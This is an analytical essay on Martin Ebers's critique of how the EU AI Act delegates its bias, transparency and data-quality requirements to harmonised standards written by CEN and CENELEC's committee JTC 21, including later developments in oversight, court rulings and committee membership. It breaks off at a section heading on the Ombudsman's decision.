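# Martin Ebers's critique of harmonised standards in the EU's proposed AI Act

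## How the 2021 proposal relied on technical standards

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, proposed a regulation on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and left most others largely unregulated. It mainly regulated high-risk AI systems, meaning those in uses or products that the Act lists as risky, such as hiring or credit scoring. The Commission set out broad duties for these systems in the law and left the technical detail to standards, which are documents setting out agreed ways of making or testing something. Private organisations would write these standards.

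The lawyer Martin Ebers objected to the proposal's reliance on technical standards in a 2021 paper, which came out in 2022 as a chapter of the Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence. Ebers was associate professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia and a research fellow at the Humboldt University of Berlin. In *Standardizing Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the paper, he described the proposal as "co-regulation through standardization" and argued that it handed private bodies decisions that needed a political debate. His objection depends on how EU product law works.

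Under the proposal, a firm that builds software for ranking job applications and sells it to employers is a provider, meaning a company or body that develops an AI system and places it on the EU market under its own name. Recruitment software counts as high-risk. According to the proposal's recitals (the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law), such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination, for example against women, people with disabilities or certain ethnic groups.

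### From the New Approach to the New Legislative Framework

The 2021 proposal followed a regulatory model that dates from 1985. Before then, European lawmakers tried to align national product rules by writing technical specifications into the law, which was slow because governments had to agree on every detail. Under the "New Approach" adopted that year, the law would state only the results a product had to achieve, and European standards organisations would work out how to achieve them. McFadden, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence*, put the share of European standards now developed this way at roughly 20%.

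In 2008 the EU overhauled the system and added common rules on how firms show that a product complies and how authorities police the market. The system has since been called the New Legislative Framework, and it covers machinery, toys and medical devices. Cars and aircraft remained outside it. In its memorandum, the Commission classes them under "Old Approach" legislation, to which the AI proposal would not directly apply.

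Under the framework, a manufacturer affixes the CE mark to a product, such as a toy or a phone charger, to declare that it meets EU requirements. The product can then circulate in every Member State. According to Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the AI Act was the first to use standards and the CE mark to attest to compliance with fundamental rights. A standard for hiring software, for example, would have to deal with discrimination, whereas a toy standard deals with hazards such as sharp edges and small parts.

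### From Article 10 to a harmonised standard

The 2021 proposal set out its essential requirements, the broadly worded legal duties that a product must meet, in Articles 9 to 15. They covered risk management, data, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 10, on data, matters most for the hiring firm. It required the data used to train and test a system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete".

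Suppose the firm trains its software on an employer's records of who applied and who was hired over ten years. It is hard to say whom these data should represent. They may match the people who applied then but differ considerably from the people applying now, or from everyone qualified to apply. If managers used to turn down qualified women, the records show those decisions accurately, and Article 10 did not specify whether an accurate record of an unfair decision is an "error". The requirement that data be complete is even harder to apply, since no employer knows how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

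In Recital 44, the European Commission gave a little more guidance. It asked for data that were "sufficiently" relevant and representative for the system's purpose, with suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom employers would use it. It also supported letting providers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. But neither the article nor the recital contained a measure or a threshold. Ebers pointed out that the proposal did not specify which biases existing law prohibits or how a provider should reduce them.

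To fill such gaps, the Commission issues a standardisation request, a formal order to standards organisations to write particular standards by a set date. In the procedure McFadden and colleagues describe, the Commission drafts the request after consulting industry, small firms, consumers, employers' and workers' organisations, and the Member States. A committee of Member States then votes on the draft, and the Commission sends it to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. A standard that one of them writes in response is a harmonised standard.

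CEN and CENELEC took on the standards work for the AI Act. On the day the Act was proposed, they announced a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, with the Danish standards body as its secretariat, though the Commission dates the committee to June 2021. In such committees, experts from companies, universities, public bodies and elsewhere draft the standards. They join through their national standards bodies, usually for a fee, and those bodies comment on the draft and vote on it.

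Harmonised standards could specify what Article 10 requires in practice. Suppose hiring software shortlists 200 of 1,000 male applicants and 120 of 1,000 female applicants. A standard could require the provider to compare the two rates, 20% and 12%, and to treat any gap above a stated size as a sign that the training data need correcting. It could require the provider to compare only applicants with similar qualifications, which might shrink or eliminate the gap. Or it could set no figure and require only that the provider choose a test, give reasons for the choice and keep a record. A firm could work with any of these standards, but how the 1,000 women were treated would depend on which one applied.

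Once CEN and CENELEC have adopted a standard, the Commission assesses it against the request and the law. A Member State or the European Parliament may object that the standard falls short of the requirements it is supposed to cover. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. This citation gives the standard its legal effect, and without it a European standard on data quality, for example, is only useful advice. The Commission explains on its question-and-answer page about AI standards that an annex to each cited standard will match its clauses to the provisions of the Act, so that providers can see which duties it covers.

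### What the standard would do for the provider

Under the presumption of conformity, a product that follows a cited harmonised standard counts as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. Article 40 of the proposal applied this rule to high-risk AI. If the hiring firm followed a cited standard on data, authorities would have to presume that it had complied with Article 10. They could still try to prove otherwise, but the European Commission explains that the burden of proof would be on them.

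Providers could choose not to follow harmonised standards. Recital 61 called compliance with them "a means" of demonstrating conformity, and the Commission wrote in its memorandum that providers could develop their own solutions from general engineering or scientific knowledge. A provider that did not apply the relevant standards in full would have extra work, however, because Article 17 required it to document how it would meet the requirements instead. The proposal was stricter on some points, such as logging, where Article 12 required a system's functions to conform to "recognised standards or common specifications". Common specifications were technical rules that the Commission could adopt itself under Article 41. Gornet and Maxwell consider harmonised standards voluntary in theory but close to obligatory in practice, because any other route takes more time and money and requires the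 provider to prove conformity itself.

Under Article 43, providers of most stand-alone systems, including hiring software, would check their own systems before sale. The provider would assess the system against Articles 9 to 15, sign an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and enter the system in a public EU database. It would also have to keep its documents for ten years. The main exception was remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. The Commission foresaw that a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a Member State, would check these systems, but a provider that applied harmonised standards could in some cases do without the outside check. AI inside products such as medical devices would go through the existing checks for those products.

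After the sale, national market surveillance authorities could demand the firm's documents, investigate and order corrections, and the proposal provided for fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Before the sale, no outsider would have to look at the ten years of hiring records. The firm would assess them itself. If it used the harmonised standard, which the legislature had not written, the rigour of its assessment would depend largely on how demanding that standard was.

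A Member State that found a harmonised standard too lenient could do little about it alone. Its parliament might, for example, want to require hiring software to meet a stricter test before anyone could sell it there. But the proposal rested on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to replace differing national rules with common ones for the sake of the internal market. Recital 1 barred Member States from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the regulation explicitly authorised them to. Recital 67 added that they should not create unjustified obstacles for systems that comply and bear the CE mark. In Ebers's reading, a Member State that imposed additional requirements on a product covered by a harmonised standard would risk an infringement action, in which the Commission takes the state to the EU's Court of Justice.

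The bar concerned only requirements for the product, and the proposal left existing law on discrimination and data protection in force. Under Recital 41, a system's place on the high-risk list did not make its use lawful under other rules. A woman whom the software had unfairly screened out could therefore still bring a discrimination claim against the employer, even if the software had a CE mark. But she could do so only after the fact, and she would first have to find out what had happened.

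### Why the Commission chose this model

The Commission gave most of its practical reasons for this approach in its memorandum. It wanted a law that was as neutral as possible between technologies and would not need rewriting whenever methods changed, so the articles set broad requirements and left the "precise technical solutions" to standards or to the provider. The Commission called this flexibility particularly important because it let providers take account of scientific and technical progress. A statute that prescribed one statistical test for hiring data in 2021 might well have been outdated before it came into force.

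Expertise was another reason to rely on standards. The Commission described its requirements as "already state-of-the-art for many diligent operators", and the standards system is a way of collecting what such firms know. Gornet and Maxwell criticise using standards to certify respect for fundamental rights, but they accept that industry brings the standards organisations expertise that technical requirements need. The Commission reasoned similarly about self-assessment, arguing that AI was a young field, that few people could audit it, and that professional certifiers had their experience in product safety, where the risks were different. It therefore proposed to limit outside checks "at least in an initial phase".

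The Commission also argued for standards on grounds of cost and legal certainty. According to the memorandum, they would help providers to comply and "minimise their costs". A small firm selling hiring software could buy a standard and follow it, when it might otherwise have to pay lawyers and statisticians to work out what "representative" means. It would also know in advance what an authority was likely to accept. The same standard would count in all Member States. Some governments were already considering their own AI rules, and the Commission wanted to prevent the rules from differing between countries.

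These last arguments are sound only if the standards exist. Until the Commission has cited a standard, there is no presumption of conformity, and the hiring firm has only the general terms of Article 10 to follow. Ebers reports that the Commission, in the impact assessment accompanying the proposal, assumed that a large set of relevant harmonised standards could be ready within three to four years (2024 or 2025). It expected the passage of the law and the transition period to take about as long, so that providers would have the standards by the time their duties began.

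## Ebers's argument against leaving the requirements to standards bodies

Ebers objected that the Commission had left private bodies to answer questions that belong to lawmakers. He made this argument at length in the handbook chapter *Standardizing AI* (2022) and condensed it in his summary article. He did not object to technical standards as such. Ebers, Hoch and colleagues (2021), in *The European Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, credited them with spreading technology quickly and helping different systems work together.

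In the summary, Ebers starts from the wording of the requirements. Article 10 gave no measure of bias, and Article 13 required a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. An employer who receives a ranked list of applicants might understand it better with the three factors that counted most for each person, and better still with the weight of every factor. Article 13 did not specify how much of this was sufficient. Ebers and colleagues add that the EU's earlier policy papers had focused on explainability, whereas the proposal referred only to interpretability and did not clarify the term. The provider also owed this transparency only to the user, in this case the employer, so a rejected applicant could not demand an explanation under Article 13.

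### Two meanings of "unbiased"

The openness of the text matters even more for bias. According to Ebers and colleagues, "bias" has no generally accepted definition, and some notions of fairness are incompatible. An example, not Ebers's own, shows how. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. Software that selects exactly the qualified applicants makes no mistakes, but it selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Software that selects 50 of each gives both groups the same rate, but even if it picks the best candidates within each group, it rejects 10 qualified men and selects 10 unqualified women.

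Either program could count as unbiased. Someone who thinks a job should go to whoever can do it will prefer the first. The second will appeal more to someone who thinks women had fewer chances to qualify, or who distrusts the employer's idea of "qualified". Suppose managers had wrongly marked 20 capable women as unqualified. Then 60 women were really qualified, and the program that seemed to make no mistakes passed over 20 of them. No one could tell this from the hiring records alone.

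*Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) cites a real case of this conflict, the dispute over COMPAS, software that estimates whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica judged it by whether its errors fell equally on different groups, while its developer, Northpointe, judged it by whether a given score meant the same risk in each group. In an invented example, 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. The software labels 50 people in A and 20 in B as high-risk, and 80% of those labels are correct in each group. It therefore wrongly labels 10 of the 50 people in A who will not reoffend (20%), and 4 of the 80 in B (5%). The label is equally reliable for both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to receive it in A as in B.

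More data or better statistics would not show which measure is right, because the measures address different questions about what people owe one another. A committee that wrote one of them into a harmonised standard would therefore be choosing between values. If it instead let each provider pick a measure and document the reasons, a private firm would make that choice, with an even weaker claim to speak for the public. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) likewise argue in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* that standards on fairness or transparency inevitably require answers to "hard normative questions".

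Discrimination law narrows a standards committee's options, but the committee may not be able to simply apply it. Ebers and colleagues cite research finding "inconsistencies, ambiguities, and shortcomings" in how that law deals with algorithms. This first step is the strongest part of Ebers's argument.

### Why AI is hard to standardise

Ebers also doubted, for several practical reasons, that the standards bodies could do the work well. AI changes so quickly that a standard may soon be obsolete. Its risks also differ by use, so a hospital and a bank need different tests. Some systems keep learning after their release, so one that passes a test in January may behave differently in June. The quality of many systems also depends on the data they receive. Hiring software, for example, might work well on one employer's applicants but badly on another's. This makes it hard to write criteria that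 anyone can verify in every setting.

Another difficulty Ebers lists is that AI systems are "sociotechnical", meaning that their effects depend on people and institutions as well as on the technology. If a recruiter interviews only the ten applicants an AI system ranks highest, a small error in the ranking can keep someone from getting a job. The error matters much less if the recruiter reads every application. A standard that covered only the software would not account for this difference. Ebers supported his doubts with Germany's national roadmap for AI standards, according to which work on standards for ethical AI was still at a very early stage.

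These problems are serious, but most of them would be as hard for a legislature as for a standards committee. The Commission had cited the pace of change as a reason to keep technical detail out of the law, and Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, also count this among the advantages of standards. But they see a risk that CEN and CENELEC will write standards that are either too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems. JTC 21 had already approved a technical specification on unwanted bias and a technical document on data quality, but neither directly addresses the dispute over what bias means.

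Ebers's point about expertise is weaker. In a single sentence, he says "one might wonder" whether the standards bodies know enough to translate legal requirements and ethical values into standards. *Standardisierung von KI und IoT* (Ebers 2022), the slides for a talk in Vienna in November 2022, still puts the point as a question. The summary gives no evidence about who sat on the committees or what they knew, yet it concludes that the standards bodies are "clearly overburdened". Ebers gives good reasons to think the task is difficult, but he does not show that these organisations could not recruit the lawyers, ethicists and statisticians they would need.

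### Standards as rules without a legislature

Ebers accepts that harmonised standards are formally voluntary but sees "no doubt" that the bodies writing them exercise rule-making power. The German industry association Bitkom (2020), commenting on a planned revision of the Commission's guide to EU product rules, called the idea that harmonised standards are part of EU law "obviously wrong", because nobody has to apply them. But once the Commission has cited a standard, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, and Member States must accept the product. In his Vienna slides, Ebers adds that national standards bodies must withdraw competing standards, and that firms that breach a standard may be liable in contract or tort.

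Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) make at least as strong a claim in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They call CEN and CENELEC arguably the most important actors in the proposal, although its text mentions neither, and conclude that standardisation is arguably "where the real rule-making" will occur. They think essential requirements are often too general for a firm to apply directly. Under Article 9 of the proposal, even a provider that chose not to follow harmonised standards would have had to take them into account in its risk management.

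Public authorities would have had much the same problem. Ebers and colleagues point out that, without precise requirements in the law, national authorities lack criteria for judging whether a provider has broken it. An inspector examining the hiring software would probably use the harmonised standard too. Bitkom is right that the law lets a provider prove compliance by other means, but in practice the effect is closer to what Ebers describes.

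Ebers therefore asks who controls the standards organisations. The European Parliament and the Member States can object to a harmonised standard, but he notes that neither has a binding veto. The Commission's influence is also limited. Ebers quotes its Blue Guide of 2016, a handbook on EU product rules, which places the technical contents of standards under the "entire responsibility" of the standards organisations. According to the guide, EU legislation provides no procedure for public authorities to "systematically verify or approve" those contents.

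The quotation needs some care because the Commission published a revised guide on 29 June 2022, a month before Ebers's chapter appeared online, according to *Blue Guide updated*, a notice from KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation. The 2012 Standardisation Regulation also requires the Commission to assess compliance together with the standards organisations, as Bitkom notes. In his slides, Ebers acknowledges that the Commission can refuse to publish a standard's reference but maintains that it does not check the content. The claim in his summary that the Commission's review is largely formal is easier to defend.

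Public participation could make up for some of this, but Ebers considers it too weak. Under the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC, interest groups can read documents, comment and submit technical contributions, but they cannot vote. If the two bodies adopt a standard that an international organisation has already written, European groups have no active part in it. There are also practical obstacles for a group such as an association of disabled jobseekers that wanted to influence the standard on hiring data. It would probably have no experience of standards work, and it would generally have to pay a fee and send someone to meetings in different parts of Europe, possibly for years. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace similar complaints about consumers' weak position back to 1990. They also note that a standard usually costs a few hundred euros, so members of the public may have to pay to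 read the rules that affect them.

The courts are the last possible check, but Ebers thinks the EU's Court of Justice is unlikely to rule on whether a harmonised standard is valid, even though it had already ruled that it could interpret one. A challenge could come directly, through an action to annul an EU measure, or indirectly, when a national court asks the Court of Justice whether the measure is valid. Either way, the Court can review only acts of EU institutions. A private organisation writes the standard, so the only such act is the Commission's decision to publish its reference. A court could check that decision for errors, but it would have little of substance to review if the Commission had looked mainly at formalities. Someone who thought the standard's test for bias unjust would have no obvious way to bring that complaint to the Court.

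Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius agree with Ebers about Parliament's lack of a veto and the difficulty of participation, but while he expects too little judicial review, they think effective review could threaten the whole system. In their reading, the Court is slowly recognising that standards bodies cannot escape judicial scrutiny when they in effect make rules for the EU. Yet the New Legislative Framework, they argue, depends on treating the standards as private work. If the Court treated them as public rules, it might have to find that the Commission had unlawfully delegated its power, under a doctrine that goes back to 1958. They write that the AI Act might plant a "constitutional bomb" under the framework by adding fundamental rights to it.

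### Ebers's remedies

Ebers wanted the EU to settle fundamental ethical and legal questions through ordinary legislation, after a debate open to industry, consumer associations and civil society. Standards bodies would then work out the details for specific applications. Because even those details can have wide consequences, he also proposed changes to the standards process. Groups representing society could receive voting rights, rights of appeal, seats in technical bodies and free access to standards for non-commercial use.

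In the summary he writes that the Act "should establish legally binding obligations" regarding the essential requirements. The requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the proposal were already binding, so he must mean more specific obligations. Ebers and colleagues say these should cover which forms of algorithmic discrimination to prohibit, how to mitigate bias, what type and degree of transparency to require, and how to explain AI-driven decisions comprehensibly.

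A good practical argument for settling such questions in the law is that a standard has to work within the requirements the legislature has set. *It's complicated* (2025), on algorithmic fairness and the AI Act, gives the example of a law that requires discrimination tests for a system's input data but not for its output. A standard under such a law may not be able to go further, and it may give people a false sense of safety. A company could then follow the standard on data and still sell hiring software that treats women unfairly. The legislature could close that gap, which a standards committee could not reliably do.

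But legislators might not agree on the answers. If the Commission had proposed that hiring software must select men and women at equal rates, some governments would probably have objected that this penalises qualified men. Others might have objected to a rule that allowed a gap of 20 percentage points. A broad word like "bias" lets people who disagree about its meaning vote for the same law. The legislature would also have to answer the same questions for other uses on the high-risk list. Equal rates might seem reasonable for job interviews but less so for loans, since lending to people who cannot repay can harm them.

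Article 10's requirement that data be "free of errors" was precise and among the strictest in the proposal, but Ebers and colleagues considered it impossible to meet. They pointed out that some techniques protect privacy by deliberately adding small errors to the data. They suggested that the law should instead require appropriate measures to ensure error-free data. That wording is more realistic, but it reintroduces a broad term, "appropriate", that someone else has to define.

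It is also hard to separate fundamental questions from technical ones. Suppose the law required providers to compare selection rates and left the permitted gap to a standard. With 1,000 female applicants, the choice between 5 and 15 percentage points could affect 100 of them, even though it looks technical. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observe that even ordinary safety standards involve value judgements about acceptable risk. They also mention that existing toy standards can be narrow, with separate ones for trampolines and chemistry sets. Standards for specific applications, as Ebers proposed, would leave committees with smaller value judgements but would not eliminate them. His plan therefore depends more on reforming the standards process than the reform's place at the end of his summary suggests. He wrote that such reforms could offset the negative effects of private rule-making "at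 least in part".

Davis and Schmidt write that the lawmaker's decision to defer these questions to standards bodies is "easy to criticise", and that solutions within the EU's chosen framework are harder to find. This is a fair reply to a critic who wants the committees to stop making value judgements altogether, but it is weaker against Ebers's more modest proposals, such as free access to standards or a right of appeal, which would not require legislators to agree on a theory of fairness.

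### Ebers's later writing on the Act

In his Vienna slides of November 2022, Ebers repeated the argument and most of the remedies. His emphasis had changed by the time the EU adopted the Act in 2024. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he examined how to implement the Act in proportion to the risks, and considered harmonised standards among the instruments for doing so. The study first appeared in June 2024. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, disclosed in *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024) that it had commissioned the study. According to the association, Ebers warned of overregulation and unjustified compliance costs, and found that many provisions came from rushed political compromises.

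That finding somewhat weakens his earlier remedy. In 2021 he wanted political debate to settle the fundamental questions, but he later said that the political process had produced hasty compromises on other parts of the Act. His objection to private rule-making does not depend on legislators doing better work, since elected politicians have a claim to decide such questions even when they decide badly. But a hurried legislature may also define bias poorly, and the EU would find a poor definition in the Act harder to correct than a poor standard.

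Others have continued to raise the original objection. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warned that the Act's reliance on standards could shift regulatory power towards private actors. After the EU postponed some of the Act's deadlines, a legal scholar argued in Verfassungsblog (2026) that the Act's problems lay mostly in its design, and gave Article 40, on harmonised standards, as an example.

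## Who controls the standards and who takes part in writing them

Sebastian Hallensleben (2025), writing as chair of JTC 21 in *Generative AI and international standardization*, calls standardisation "not democratic, even though voting does play a role". In his account, its legitimacy comes from consensus and inclusion. A committee works on a draft until most stakeholders, in practice nearly all of them, can agree on it. The committee must also include everyone the standard would affect, and its chair and secretary must seek out missing groups.

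The European Commission relies more on its own oversight. It defended the process in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, had complained that the process for AI standards was closed to the public and dominated by large technology companies. The Commission answered that standardisation is private, market-driven work and industry has a central role because it has the technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards. On this view, public control comes from the Commission, which orders the standards, follows the drafting and reviews the result before citing it.

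Consensus protects a group only if the group has a representative at the meetings who can follow the discussion. It can also produce vague standards. A committee that disagrees about whether hiring software must select men and women at equal rates can still reach near-unanimity by telling providers to address any relevant disparity, which leaves the disagreement unresolved. Much therefore depends on how thoroughly the Commission checks the drafts.

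### What the Commission can control

The EU's 2024 AI Act kept the basic arrangement. Article 40 still provides for the presumption of conformity, according to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*. Legislators added a requirement that the Commission consult an advisory forum and a board of Member State representatives when it prepares a standardisation request. They also told participants in standards work to promote a balanced representation of interests, but set no quotas and added no voting rights.

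Article 41, on common specifications, changed more. Under the 2021 proposal, the Commission could write its own technical rules whenever it considered the harmonised standards insufficient. Under the final text, it must first ask a standards organisation for a standard. It can act only if the organisation refuses, misses the deadline, or delivers something that departs from the request or does too little for fundamental rights, and only if no cited standard covers the requirement and none is expected within a reasonable time. The Commission can therefore write its own rules if CEN and CENELEC produce a weak standard on bias, but only after they have had the chance to write an adequate one. Parliament would not vote on those rules, since the Commission adopts common specifications with a committee of Member States.

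*European standardization in flux*, a June 2026 study by Hennessy and Mügge, describes a separate reform of voting. Regulation 2022/2480 amended the Standardisation Regulation so that only representatives of national standards bodies take decisions on standards the Commission has requested. The Commission was mainly worried about ETSI, the telecommunications standards organisation, where some multinationals had acquired more votes than the bodies representing all stakeholders in a country. The reform prevents a company from buying that kind of influence over a requested standard. The change mattered less for JTC 21, because national bodies already cast the votes in CEN and CENELEC. Many of those bodies are private associations, and the reform gave no vote to consumer groups or trade unions.

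The Commission has also been much more involved in the drafting than usual. According to its reply, seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They attend plenary and working group meetings, explain the law to the experts and comment on drafts, but they neither vote nor write the text. Two members of JTC 21 told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had intervened when a working group's output did not fit the Act. Hennessy and Mügge treat this account with caution because it rests on a few confidential interviews. A Commission policymaker told them that people win arguments in standards work only by knowing the subject better, not through political pressure.

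In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the Act. The Commission normally leaves such assessments to outside consultants, but it used its own staff for AI and plans to do so again for the final versions. The officials used the consultants' checklist, which covers, among other things, whether a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, whether others could reproduce its tests, and whether it avoids interpreting the law. They found a number of problems and told JTC 21 what they expected instead.

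The Commission has already rejected one existing standard on substantive grounds. It considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI, could satisfy Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. It decided that the standard was unsuitable because it uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act. Hennessy and Mügge explain that the standard covers risks to an organisation's operations, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights.

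Ebers's claim in his Vienna slides that the Commission does not check the content of standards is therefore wrong for AI, at least since 2025. But the review still supports his broader argument, because the Act gives officials no measure of bias to check a standard against. Suppose one draft told providers of hiring software to correct any gap of more than ten percentage points between men's and women's selection rates, and another told them to compare only equally qualified applicants. Both drafts could be clear and reproducible, so an official would have to choose between them on some other ground or leave the choice to the committee. The checklist makes this harder, because a standard cannot put a number on "bias" without interpreting the word.

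If the official did choose, a public authority would at least have made the decision, but it would still not have gone through Parliament. The official's choice would also weaken Hallensleben's defence, because a standard steered by the Commission owes less to agreement among stakeholders. Hennessy and Mügge warn that open interference in the working groups could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. Their warning refers partly to the shortened procedure for late drafts that CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025, which they would consider exceptional interference if the Commission had pressed for it.

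The Commission's strongest power is to refuse citation, but doing so would leave providers with no harmonised standard to rely on. Common specifications could fill the gap, but in February 2026 the Commission was not planning any, which makes a threat to replace a bad standard less convincing. The Commission preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps issue guidance, and it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

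### What the courts have decided

Ebers expected little help from the Court of Justice, and two rulings bear on whether he was right. In James Elliott Construction (October 2016), an Irish builder had sued a supplier over stone fill that damaged a building. The contract referred to a harmonised standard, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret that standard. The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private organisation writes it. One reason was that the Commission must subject the standards organisations' work to "detailed monitoring" and confirm that the final drafts comply before it publishes their references. The Court did not decide whether it could strike down a standard.

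The ruling nevertheless made it harder for the Commission to disclaim responsibility for the standards. In January 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produced or how they produced it. The European Ombudsman's letter opening its inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, called this difficult to reconcile with recent case law. In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, though it still described the technical content as a matter for the standards organisations. It also listed changes it had made since James Elliott, such as publishing references to standards in the legislation series of the Official Journal instead of among its notices.

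In the second case, two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged the Commission's refusal to give them copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Court ruled in their favour in March 2024. It held that people must be able to find out what the law is, and that there was therefore an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that form part of EU law. It did not settle whether copyright can protect such standards.

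The ruling partly provides one of Ebers's remedies for the AI Act, free access to standards. An association of jobseekers could request the cited standard on bias from the Commission instead of buying it, but only after the committee had made its choices. The Commission argues that the ruling does not apply to drafts, agendas or minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only on citation. It says it must refuse to release these documents because doing so would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The European Ombudsman considered the matter less settled. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on whether the public interest might also justify releasing documents from the drafting process.

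Neither ruling resolves Ebers's question about validity. He had doubts about judicial review partly because the Commission looked mainly at formalities before citing a standard. The more closely it now reviews the content, the weaker that reason becomes, because a judge could ask whether its officials erred in concluding that a standard protected applicants adequately. A judge would still have to apply the Act's general wording and might well defer to the Commission on a technical question.

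### Who sits in JTC 21

Hallensleben describes the AI work as Europe's biggest standardisation effort to date. Writing before 2025, he reported that more than 140 experts took part in JTC 21 and another 1,000 to 2,000 contributed through about 24 national committees that follow its work. The dispute is about whom these people represent.

In *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. Two months later, the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire about the nationality, gender and interests of the experts in the working groups. According to the Commission, the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half.

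The two findings could both be true, because the result depends largely on how consultants are classified. In a group of 100 experts, for example, 40 might work for companies, 15 might be self-employed consultants and 45 might come from universities, public bodies and civil society. Counting the consultants with the companies gives business a majority of 55. If the consultants describe themselves as independent and are counted with the others, the non-business group has a majority of 60. Corporate Europe Observatory counts consultants with companies because a consultant may be working for a client whose name the other experts do not know. It wants consultants to disclose their clients.

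The figures may also differ because they cover different people. One is a count of the committee's members, while the other is based on the working group experts who chose to answer. The Commission gave neither the number of replies nor the size of each category, so "more than half" could include many independents and few civil society groups. It says the results are on CEN and CENELEC's online platform, where reading documents requires a personal login. Until someone publishes the data, the questionnaire is weak evidence against the charge that industry dominates.

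Outsiders cannot easily count how many experts work for which employers. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The code of conduct also bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the necessary expertise. This is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but it does not explain why experts should not have to disclose them. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

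Headcounts are a poor measure of influence. Hallensleben acknowledges that some experts work full-time on standards for large companies, while those from universities and civil society often fit the work around other duties and struggle to pay for travel. The full-time experts also know the procedures better, so they "find it easier to advance the agenda of their employer". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reported similar obstacles in 2023, when the work was at an earlier stage. Experts it interviewed pointed to the time required, the complexity of the process and the strength of industry in it.

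The EU funds four recognised stakeholder organisations to try to reduce this imbalance. The Commission calls them "Annex III organisations", after the annex to the Standardisation Regulation that sets the criteria for them. All four follow JTC 21's work. The Commission's reply gives their average yearly grants, which cover standards of every kind, and describes their work in the committee.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
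|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group that handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all working groups |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mainly monitors the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group and is active in several working groups |

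These roles are more substantial than Ebers's account suggests. The inclusiveness task group, which SBS and ETUC started, has met since January 2023. It helps produce ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which tells outsiders what the committees are working on and had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC wrote to the Ombudsman. Other groups also take part, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies. Equinet's participation is especially relevant to hiring software because its members deal with discrimination.

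Still, only national bodies vote on the finished drafts, so Ebers's complaint that interest groups cannot vote remains valid. The four grants to these groups total about €4.2 million a year and cover all European standards, from toys to construction. The union confederation, which might be expected to speak for people rejected by employers' screening software, receives the least. SBS has the most prominent post, but the small firms it represents include companies that sell such software.

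Ebers also warned that European groups play no active part when CEN and CENELEC adopt an international standard. Hennessy and Mügge estimate that about 20 of the 82 AI standards that the international committee has published or begun overlap with JTC 21's programme and are marked as contributing to harmonised standards. Recognised organisations have a right to join European committees, but international committees decide case by case whether to admit them, and some have rejected SBS, ETUC and ECOS. JTC 21 can amend an international text before adopting it, which gives these groups a later chance to object, but by then others have chosen the text's basic concepts.

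### The Ombudsman's decision

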